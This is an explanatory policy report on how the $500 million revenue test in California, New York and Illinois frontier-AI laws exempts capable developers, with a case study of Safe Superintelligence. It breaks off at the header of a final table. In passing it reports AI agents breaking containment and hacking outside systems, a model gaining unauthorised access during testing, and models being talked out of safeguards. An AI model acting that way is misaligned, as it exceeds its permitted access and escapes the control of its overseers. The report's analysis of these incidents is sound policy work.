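# Capable AI developers that revenue-based coverage thresholds miss

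## How a revenue threshold decides which AI developers are covered

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws to reduce the chance that a very capable AI model helps cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a billion-dollar cyberattack. The main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. One objection to the revenue threshold is that a developer's low revenue doesn't make a model trained with a given amount of computation any safer. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the California bill passed, called such thresholds "politically understandable but logically inconsistent". Its writer thought the risks were small and the bill not worth its costs for companies of any size, so the objection rests on the law's own purpose rather than on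 fear of AI.

### Compute, weights and distillation

To train a model, a developer runs text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and repeatedly corrects them until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses FLOP for the size of a training run and FLOPS for the capacity of the hardware. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second reaches 10^26 in about eleven and a half days, and a cluster a tenth as fast takes just under four months. A compute test treats the two runs alike because they use the same number of operations.

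"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The state laws instead define it as a model trained using more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later rounds of training that turn a raw model into a usable one (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Some of the gaps in coverage arise because the legal definition only partly matches the ordinary meaning.

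Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run or modify the model, possibly without the developer ever knowing who did. Publishing also weakens the link between use and income, since people can use an open-weight model heavily without paying its developer.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to gain similar abilities at lower cost. It makes compute harder to count because the smaller model's total may or may not include the compute used to train the stronger one. New York's legislators planned a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, then dropped it. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, naming distillation might not have helped, because the clause would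 miss small, powerful models that another method could produce.

### What a threshold stands in for

Lawmakers cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, so they use proxies that they hope track it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as two steps removed from risk. More compute tends to bring more capability, which is itself an imperfect guide to risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, still preferred compute to the other available metrics as a first filter, because regulators can quantify it, measure it early and have outsiders verify it. They did not think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs.

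Revenue is not part of that chain. The best risk-based argument for a revenue threshold is that a company with large sales probably has many customers, so a flaw in its model can do harm in many places at once. That argument is weak for open-weight models, which can spread without sales, and for a laboratory that uses a powerful model only in-house.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest official discussion of how to choose a threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill. It defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. Among the many thresholds in American law, one exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some federal record-keeping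 duties, and another places banks with at least $250 billion in assets under extra supervision. Every threshold imposes a sharp cutoff on a risk that rises gradually, and gives more weight to what officials can measure than to what worries them. The report sorts the possible thresholds for AI into four kinds.

| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees, or revenue | Partial exemption from US injury logs for firms with at most 10 employees |
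| Cost-level | Training compute, or its price | US air-pollution permits above 100 or 250 tons a year |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

A revenue test applies to a company, while compute and capability tests apply to individual models. A spending test can apply to either, depending on whether it counts spending on one model or across the whole company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan are among those who think the law should apply to the company.

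Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislatures first choose a threshold metric that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups can sensibly use headcount or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability should use test results for that ability. They then give three practical criteria. The first is determination time, or when the quantity becomes known. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but has test results only once the model exists and user numbers only after release. The second is measurability, or whether people agree on how to take the measurement. The third is external verifiability, or whether anyone outside the company can check it.

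Revenue is a practical measure because accountants know how to count it, and a company knows last year's figure before this year's training run. But it fits the threshold's purpose less well. The report calls generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable for AI, because small organisations can build influential and risky models, and because a company-wide figure may cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. It is nearly as critical of using compute alone, because models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts, better algorithms keep lowering the compute required for a given ability, and a training total doesn't measure how widely people use the model.

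California's legislators combined the two anyway. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments added a $100 million revenue line to the bill's existing compute test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", in the same package that took up several of the report's recommendations. Compute is therefore a proxy for danger, and revenue for the ability to pay for compliance. *More on SB 53* grants that the revenue line has a practical case, since safety programmes on this scale are expensive and a law that spares small firms is less likely to protect incumbents from competition. Yet revenue is a rough guide even to ability to pay, because a laboratory with billions from investors can hire compliance staff before it sells anything.

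A rule is underinclusive when it leaves out cases its purpose calls for it to cover, and overinclusive when it covers cases its purpose does not require. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that overinclusion subjects relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation. A revenue test alone would cover far too many companies. *More on SB 53* cites a count of around 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. The compute test removes nearly all of these because they license models rather than train them. The combined rule is more precise but underinclusive, and California has not treated the matter as closed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists which companies to cover among the state's early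 design choices.

### Joining tests with "and" and "or"

A developer meets the compute test (C) if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It meets the revenue test (R) if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. It meets the spending test (S) if it spends more than a set amount on AI research, development or compute, here an illustrative $1 billion a year. In this notation, the state rule is "C and R".

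A hypothetical laboratory, Alder, has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Last year it had $40 million in revenue and spent $2 billion. C and S are true of Alder, but R is false.

| Rule | Is Alder covered? |
|---|---|
| C | Yes |
| C and R | No |
| C and S | Yes |
| C and S and R | No |
| C and (R or S) | Yes |

Adding a condition with "and" can shorten the list of covered companies but never lengthen it. Adding one with "or" does the opposite. Alder is covered under a compute test alone, leaves the list when a legislature adds "and R", and returns when the legislature loosens R to "R or S".

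The placement of the brackets also affects which developers are covered. If Alder had stopped its training run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, "C and (R or S)" would miss it, whatever its revenue or spending, because it would fail the compute test. "(C and R) or S" would still cover it on spending alone, along with any company that spends a billion dollars a year on AI without training anything near the frontier.

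According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to meet the compute condition (C) as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI also met the revenue condition (R). *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier draft that set the revenue threshold at $100 million, had counted both companies as covered and mentioned reports that xAI was worth as much as $200 billion. A later California Assembly analysis lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Raising the threshold, like adding a second required condition, can remove developers from coverage but cannot add any.

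Companies can become covered as their revenue or ownership changes. CSIS treats xAI as a company the law would reach because of revenue projections in the billions. The test also counts affiliates, so a laboratory could quickly become covered if a large corporation bought it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that developers will stop just short of 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Counting affiliates prevents a company from staying under the revenue threshold simply by booking its sales through a sister firm. Stopping a training run early is a simpler way to avoid coverage, though it may reduce the model's performance.

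### Three ways to be missed

In this report, a developer is "missed" if it escapes a law's main duties altogether. A covered company may still have no duties under the law for a particular event. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That dispute is about which incidents must be reported, and changing which companies are covered would not settle it.

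Under "C and R", Alder falls into the gap that the opening objection describes. It has trained a model above the compute line and escapes coverage only because its revenue is too low, as xAI did on LawAI's count. California still requires such a developer to publish basic information about each new model, but does not require the safety framework that large developers must have. Legislators can close this gap by deleting R, lowering the revenue line or adding "or S".

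None of those repairs covers a developer whose models also fall below the compute threshold, because such models are not legally frontier models, however capable they are or however much the developer earns. One reason Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047, which used compute and training-cost thresholds, was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, soon became an example. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that its latest models fell below the compute threshold in October 2025. US government testers had found those models far easier to hijack, or to talk out of their safeguards, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

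Outsiders also have difficulty checking how much compute a developer used to train a model. Bommasani and colleagues note that this may require being able to monitor the developer's computing resources. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026, and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, but these are outside estimates. A regulator without access to a developer's records cannot be sure whether a model is above a compute threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that efficiency gains could also put more capable and riskier models below the threshold. To cover the developers of those models, a legislature would need a lower compute threshold or a capability test.

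The remaining gap is that a developer can meet both the compute and revenue tests and still escape enforcement. A foreign company may have no office, staff or assets within a state attorney general's reach. It may also decide for itself that the law does not apply. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that a policy can fail through widespread non-compliance when each company judges for itself whether it is covered. Changing C, R or S would not help, because the threshold already covers these developers and the state cannot enforce the law against them.

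Open weights make the problem harder because penalizing the developer does not recall the copies. They also put a rough limit on how long covering closed models can help, since open-weight models later reach similar capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page for October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber capabilities index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

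## The $500 million test in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted its definitions almost unchanged, so the California wording mostly determines which developers fall outside all three laws. The Act's full text is in the online archive AGORA, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

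### Who counts as a large frontier developer

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as any person or company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. Because intent counts, a lab becomes a frontier developer near the start of a large training run, months before anyone can test the finished model. A frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer".

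Gross revenue is revenue before costs, so a laboratory's profit or loss does not affect whether it counts as large. A laboratory that takes in $600 million is large even if it loses $3 billion. The definition does not limit the count to sales in California or to sales of AI.

The Act does not define gross revenues any further. In ordinary accounting, the money investors pay for new shares is capital rather than revenue, so a funding round of any size would not count toward the $500 million threshold. It is less clear whether interest counts. A laboratory that keeps $10 billion of its investors' money in the bank at 4% earns $400 million a year. If that interest counts, about $100 million in sales would take the laboratory over the threshold.

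An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controller, whether directly or through intermediate companies. If a retailer with $40 billion in sales set up a subsidiary to train a frontier model, the subsidiary would count as a large developer before it sold anything.

### What an exempt developer still owes

SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk," which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. Some of the law's duties apply to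 every developer that meets the compute test, and the rest apply only to those that also meet the revenue test.

| Subject | Frontier developer below the revenue line | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one, follow it, review it yearly |
| Report with each new model | Basic product facts | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
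| Risks from in-house use | No regular report | Summary to the state, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
| False statements | Banned on catastrophic risk | Also banned on compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of rights | Also an anonymous internal channel |
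| Civil penalty | None in the Act's penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

The main requirement an exempt developer escapes is the framework. In it, a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models in-house. It must then follow the framework. The basic report that every frontier developer must provide has almost no safety content. It lists a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. It doesn't cover whether anyone checked if the model could help build a weapon.

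Even that report is due only when a developer "deploys" a model, that is, makes it available to outsiders for something other than development or testing. A developer below the revenue threshold that keeps its best model in-house does not have to publish a report on it. The state would learn of the model only after a "critical safety incident", which generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, but also includes a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

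An exempt developer that fails to report such an incident breaks the law, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. The whistleblower rules are easier to enforce. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and a court can order a developer of any size to stop retaliating and to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the Act does not require a small developer to employ anyone in such a job.

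### How New York and Illinois adopted the test

The first version of New York's RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she criticized broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That criticism concerns vague drafting, not whether revenue or spending better indicates danger. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 nevertheless replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also narrowed the class of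 large developers and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives every frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's running costs. As in California, the penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large developers. The amended article has no whistleblower section, so a developer below the revenue threshold faces even less legal risk for breaking New York's law than for breaking California's.

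Illinois widened the gap between the two classes by adding an audit requirement for large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it too takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the new requirement, developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

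California's bill also included independent audits, starting in 2030, until amendments in September 2025 removed them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for that month's hearing. California therefore mostly has to rely on a large developer's own account of whether it follows its framework, whereas in Illinois an outside auditor will check. Illinois requires a framework and a yearly audit from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but neither from those just below that threshold. Extending only the audit to smaller developers would achieve little, because they have no framework for an auditor to check.

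### The delay before a growing company is covered

All three laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can stay exempt for most of a year after it passes $500 million. Suppose a laboratory called Birch finishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 and has no revenue that year. It starts selling access on 1 February 2027 and takes in $2 billion by the end of December. If the money arrives evenly, Birch passes $500 million before the end of April, but it remains exempt for the rest of 2027 because it had no revenue in 2026. It counts as large from 1 January 2028, after eleven months of sales.

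The delay has a lasting effect on the models Birch releases in 2027. Its new framework must cover all its frontier models, including the old ones, but a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. If Birch launches a model in December 2027 and never substantially modifies it, it never has to publish a summary for that model.

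SB 53 gives no grace period either, so Birch needs a framework on 1 January. A laboratory close to the threshold may not know whether it needs one until it closes its December accounts. The delay also applies when revenue falls. If Birch's revenue dropped to $300 million in 2028, it would remain a large developer until 1 January 2029.

Using a completed year at least gives a company a fixed figure to plan around. A test based on the previous twelve months, checked every month, would have covered Birch from May 2027. But the date when the duties began would have been harder to predict, and a company whose sales fluctuate could move in and out of coverage several times a year.

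### Avoiding the test through corporate structure

The affiliate rule prevents companies from avoiding the threshold simply by transferring sales or models to another company with the same owner. It applies only where there is common control, and SB 53 does not define control. Owning most of the voting shares would surely qualify, but a 30% stake with two board seats and a veto over new funding is harder to classify. If a large corporation paid for most of a laboratory's compute in return for non-voting shares, whether its revenue counted would depend on how a court interpreted "control".

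Licensing can have a similar effect. Suppose Birch stops selling to the public and licenses its model to Cedar, an independent company. Cedar takes in $2 billion from customers and pays Birch a fifth of it, or $400 million. Neither company is a large frontier developer, because Birch's revenue is below the $500 million threshold and Cedar, whose revenue is above it, has trained nothing. The model and its users are the same as before. Birch has given up $1.6 billion in revenue, which would make little sense if its only aim were to avoid writing a safety framework. But a laboratory that wanted a distributor anyway would get the exemption at no extra cost.

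*More on SB 53* raises a related possibility, that thresholds can favour big buyers that outsource the regulated activity to smaller, exempt firms. It also argues that a company with more than $500 million in revenue can license and customise someone else's base model and still avoid being classed as a large developer. A reader questioned this in a comment under the post, noting that the Act counts the original training run towards a modified model's compute. The objection has some force, because a customised model may well be a "frontier model" under that clause. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and a company that only fine-tunes has used little. The newsletter's reading seems better, though the drafting leaves room for dispute.

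New York's law may be harder to get around. It defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which might allow a court to treat Birch and Cedar as one developer with their combined revenue. SB 53's own list of definitions has no equivalent. New York's ownership statements could also help the regulator find hidden controllers, since a private company must name everyone who holds 5% or more. But only large developers have to file them, so a company that considers itself exempt won't submit the information that might show it is covered.

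An easier way to stay under the threshold is to delay revenue. A laboratory with $490 million in revenue by mid-December could put off a $20 million contract until January and gain a full year's exemption. All these routes are inferred from the wording, not from what any company has done. None would work against a simple compute test, because selling through someone else or signing a contract later does not change how much compute went into a model.

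### Where the $500 million came from

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to the original $100 million revenue threshold in July 2025. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis for that month's hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), traces the figure to Anthropic, which had mentioned it nine days before the hearing in a description of its own proposed transparency framework. The analysis presents the change as a response to the doubts in the governor's expert report about using compute alone. But the experts were partly worried that compute can miss risky models, and requiring a minimum revenue as well does not fix that.

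The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives no calculation or evidence for that September's increase to $500 million. The same amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took away the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer.

The amendments did not entirely favour developers. Under the July plan, a developer had duties only if it passed both the revenue and compute tests, so one with $50 million in revenue would have had none, however much compute it used. The September version created the lower class of duties for every developer above the compute threshold. As a result, developers with between $100 million and $500 million in revenue escaped the framework, while those below $100 million gained a few obligations.

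Some opponents had instead asked for the bill to focus on "model risk, not developer size". These were the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. They cited DeepSeek and quoted the expert report's advice against generic company-level thresholds. Their members include very large technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had to bear the same costs. That is a reason to be wary of their motives, but it doesn't refute their argument, and raising the revenue threshold made the problem they described worse.

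### The critique and the small-firm defence

Neil Chilson's *More on SB 53* makes the most thorough case against the revenue test. It starts from the mismatch between revenue and risk, and attributes the exemption to Wiener's coalition-building rather than to any principle.

Chilson's other objections are economic. A rule that imposes costs on some firms but not on others doing the same thing distorts the market. Because one more dollar of revenue can bring the full set of duties, a firm near the threshold also has a reason to stop growing. His example is France, where employers take on extra legal obligations at fifty employees. If potential challengers stay small, the biggest companies face less competition, which defeats part of the purpose of exempting small firms.

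The incentive to stay under $500 million depends on the cost of compliance, and neither Chilson nor the committee analyses give a figure. A laboratory whose sales are doubling every few months is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid writing a framework. The incentive is stronger for a laboratory whose revenue stays near $500 million, and stronger still in Illinois, where a laboratory that crosses the threshold must also pay an auditor.

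Chilson also objects that the test counts revenue unrelated to AI. A bank that began a frontier training run would immediately count as a large developer because of its lending revenue, while a specialist laboratory with an identical model and $100 million in sales would not. He thinks this discourages companies in other industries from building their own models. This is his weakest point in practice, because nearly all of those companies license models anyway, and a bank with billions in revenue can afford to comply.

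Chilson opposes the duties for companies of every size, so he would not fix the inconsistency by covering more developers. A legislator who accepts his critique could either remove the exemption or repeal the duties. The choice depends on how serious the risks are, which the critique does not settle.

The argument for exempting new entrants is that a safety team and a legal department cost about the same whether a firm has ten customers or ten million. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the Assembly that smaller companies were "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not carry unnecessary burdens. Small companies in general are less likely to develop such models, but the revenue test exempts only the few that have already trained a model above 10^26 FLOP or have started to.

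The bill's supporters gave a reason to doubt that such companies need financial relief. In the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final Senate vote, Wiener's office says developers above the compute line spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A safety programme costing $5 million a year would be 2.5% of a $200 million training run. The case for relief will become stronger if the price of computation keeps falling. Once a start-up can buy 10^26 operations for a few million dollars, the same programme could cost as much as training the model.

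Regulators also have limited time. According to the California Senate Rules Committee, the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out SB 53, and said it could not absorb the cost within its budget. With a team that small, it makes some sense to start with the companies that have the most customers. But the estimate includes reviewing incident reports, which the final Act assigns to the Office of Emergency Services. Dropping the revenue test would also add few companies to the large class for now. In January 2026, LawAI counted only one, xAI. New York deals with the shortage differently, by charging large developers for the cost of supervising them.

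California's legislature left the exemption open to revision, finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Chilson reads this as a near-admission that the exemption is provisional, and advises firms that rely on it to plan for losing it. In another finding, the legislature says it aims to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but the compute test already does that. The revenue test affects only smaller companies that the Act itself classes as frontier developers, and that finding gives no reason for sparing them.

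The Act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, taking into account how early, simply and verifiably a company's status can be determined. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expects that the department could propose criteria based on what models can do, as well as new figures for compute or revenue. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass another bill to change the definitions. The department must try to make the category of large developers fit "well-resourced frontier developers". That phrase describes a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales, which the current revenue test leaves out.

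## Safe Superintelligence: billions raised and no revenue

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised billions of dollars from investors and has never released a product. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. They named it after its goal of building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people (Hetzner, 2024). According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), the founders wanted to work without the distraction of revenue targets and product launches. Their decision to forgo revenue, made partly for the sake of safety, also exempts SSI from having to write a safety framework under California's law.

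### Money, computers and no product

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, a set of forecasts about the company. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, invested in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) called the investment "substantial" without giving a figure, but Verdict reported that Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, which brings the total to about $8 billion. FutureSearch warns against most other totals in circulation, having found company profiles that disagreed by billions of dollars and an automatically generated page that had invented $1.2 million in revenue.

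The deal also gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. SSI announced that it would multiply its compute tenfold within twelve months because its research had become "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Neither company said how much compute SSI already had.

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides owns part of SSI, said the company planned to launch its first model that month. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, then announced that he had access to an unnamed new model, and *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, collected the clues that it was SSI's. No launch followed. Twenty-eight months after SSI's founding, FutureSearch still counted no model, product or paper, and it cut its estimate of the chance of any release or announcement before 2027 from 38% to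 8%. Nothing public suggests that SSI had released or sold anything by early December 2026. As a private company it doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders infer that it has no revenue mainly because it has nothing to sell.

### What outsiders can tell about its legal status

SSI fails the revenue test, so it is not a large frontier developer even if it meets the compute test. Counting interest on its investors' money as revenue would not change that, because $8 billion at 4% would earn $320 million a year, which is still below the threshold.

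SSI could cross the threshold through an affiliate's revenue, without any sales of its own. Nvidia earns far more than $500 million a year, but $5 billion would buy only about 14% of SSI at its last known valuation, and less at a higher one. That stake is unlikely to give Nvidia control unless the contract grants it unusual powers. According to FutureSearch, Meta reportedly tried to buy the whole company in June 2025, but SSI turned it down. If the sale had gone through, SSI would have met the revenue condition immediately, even though it would have had the same researchers and computers and still no product.

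It is not publicly known whether SSI has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it has the money to do so. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of that size would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. At that price, the $3 billion SSI had raised before Nvidia's latest investment would have paid for more than forty runs, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

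The hardware SSI is buying would also be enough to reach 10^26 operations. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028, the second most among six new laboratories it compared. If SSI filled that capacity with chips like Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, it could run roughly 207,000 of them at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. If each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they would perform 10^26 operations in two weeks, and Vera Rubin systems are faster.

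Sutskever's research ideas give reason to doubt that a compute threshold would cover SSI. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarised by 机器之心, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and argued that the field was returning to an age of research. He said more data and compute would still bring progress, but probably not another fundamental leap, because current models generalise much worse than people do. A laboratory that holds this view may spend its compute on many small experiments. SB 53 counts operations separately for each model, so SSI could use far more than 10^26 operations in a year without any single model exceeding the threshold.

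SB 53 does not require a developer to announce that it has passed the compute threshold, and SSI would owe no public report on a model it kept in-house, even one trained with 10^27 operations. The chip supplier Nvidia says it invested in SSI after gaining "rare access" to its research, so Nvidia has probably learned more about that research than California could from SB 53's routine reports.

Whether SSI exceeds SB 53's compute threshold still matters to the company's staff of about fifty, because the law's whistleblower and incident-reporting rules apply only to developers above it. If SSI is below the threshold, the law gives it no duties.

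Cost is a poor reason to exempt SSI, because a safety programme costing $5 million a year would use less than a tenth of one percent of the money it has raised. Staffing is a better reason, since five people working on compliance would be a tenth of the company, but SSI can hire five more people if it can raise $5 billion from one investor.

### Risks that need no customers

Some of the dangers SB 53 is meant to reduce can arise before a company has any revenue. A thief who copies a model's weight files gets its abilities whether or not the laboratory has customers. Theft from a secretive laboratory could be worse in one respect, because outside researchers would not have tested the model and people defending against it would not know what it could do.

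A laboratory can also use an unreleased model for its own research, to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. FutureSearch expects SSI to reach a frontier-class model around April 2031 without showing the public anything before then. It gives a 42% chance that SSI stays completely silent through 2028, and only a 28% chance that SSI's first public output comes by then and is a product or service it could charge for. FutureSearch admits that it struggles to forecast SSI, so these numbers are rough. But if they are approximately right, SSI could work on very capable models for years before the revenue test covered it.

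A developer can lose control of a model that only its employees are using. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic’s share prospectus disclosed incidents in which its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. These incidents did not require any action by customers. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so the revenue threshold did not exempt it. A laboratory with no revenue could run the same kind of security test on the same kind of model without having to publish how it manages the risk.

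Defenders of the threshold can answer that a laboratory without users exposes fewer people to its mistakes, and the same prospectus supports them. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. Applied to first-half revenue, that is $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, more than the $500 million threshold. Breaking a usage policy need not be dangerous, but SSI has no customers who could break one, and only about fifty people, all chosen by the company, could misuse its models.

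Having no customers reduces some risks more than others. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon needs access to it, so having no customers removes much of that danger as long as nobody steals the weights. It does much less to reduce the risk of a model escaping human control, because the company's staff can run one themselves.

Having no customers may also reduce the pressure to rush, as the founders planned, but that depends on how patient the investors are. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports estimates that some investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. According to FutureSearch, Sutskever has softened the original plan, saying that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release.

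### When OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have been covered

If revenue always followed soon after release, the exemption would end at about the time the public became exposed. Anthropic's early years are a good check on this because its finances are now largely public. About six months after launching its Claude models in March 2023, Anthropic told investors that its revenue was running at $100 million a year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic forecasts more than $850m in annualized revenue rate by 2024-end* (2023). Its total revenue for 2023 was therefore far below $500 million.

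Anthropic's yearly revenue rate had reached $1 billion by December 2024, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That rate scales up recent sales to a full year, whereas California's threshold applies to actual revenue for the calendar year. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelve-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, which implies about $380 million for 2024. The company would therefore have been exempt throughout 2025, even though its yearly rate had passed $5 billion, ten times the threshold, by August (Anthropic, 2025). It would have met the revenue condition only on 1 January 2026, two years and nine months after launching Claude.

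Anthropic was already spending as much as a large company in 2024. Dina reports that it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times the 2024 figure, so it must have spent about $2.4 billion in 2024. That is more than six times its revenue that year, and it would have met a spending test. It would also have met the revenue condition a year earlier if the California bill had kept its original, lower threshold of $100 million.

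OpenAI was further below the threshold when it built GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023. Its 2022 revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars, according to press reports. OpenAI would have been exempt for all of 2023, when it had the most capable model on the market, unless a court had found that Microsoft, its main investor, controlled it.

Whether Elon Musk's xAI meets a revenue threshold depends on its affiliates' revenue. The company trained Grok 3 in late 2024 and early 2025 and released it in February 2025. Press reports put xAI's own 2024 sales at around $100 million. In March 2025 it merged with X, the social network Musk had bought in 2022, which took in more than $2 billion in 2024. The two companies' revenue clearly counted together after the merger, and probably before it too, because Musk ran both.

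The table applies California's present rule to these years.

| Developer | Revenue | Year it decides | Over $500 million? | Over 10^26 operations? | Large? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
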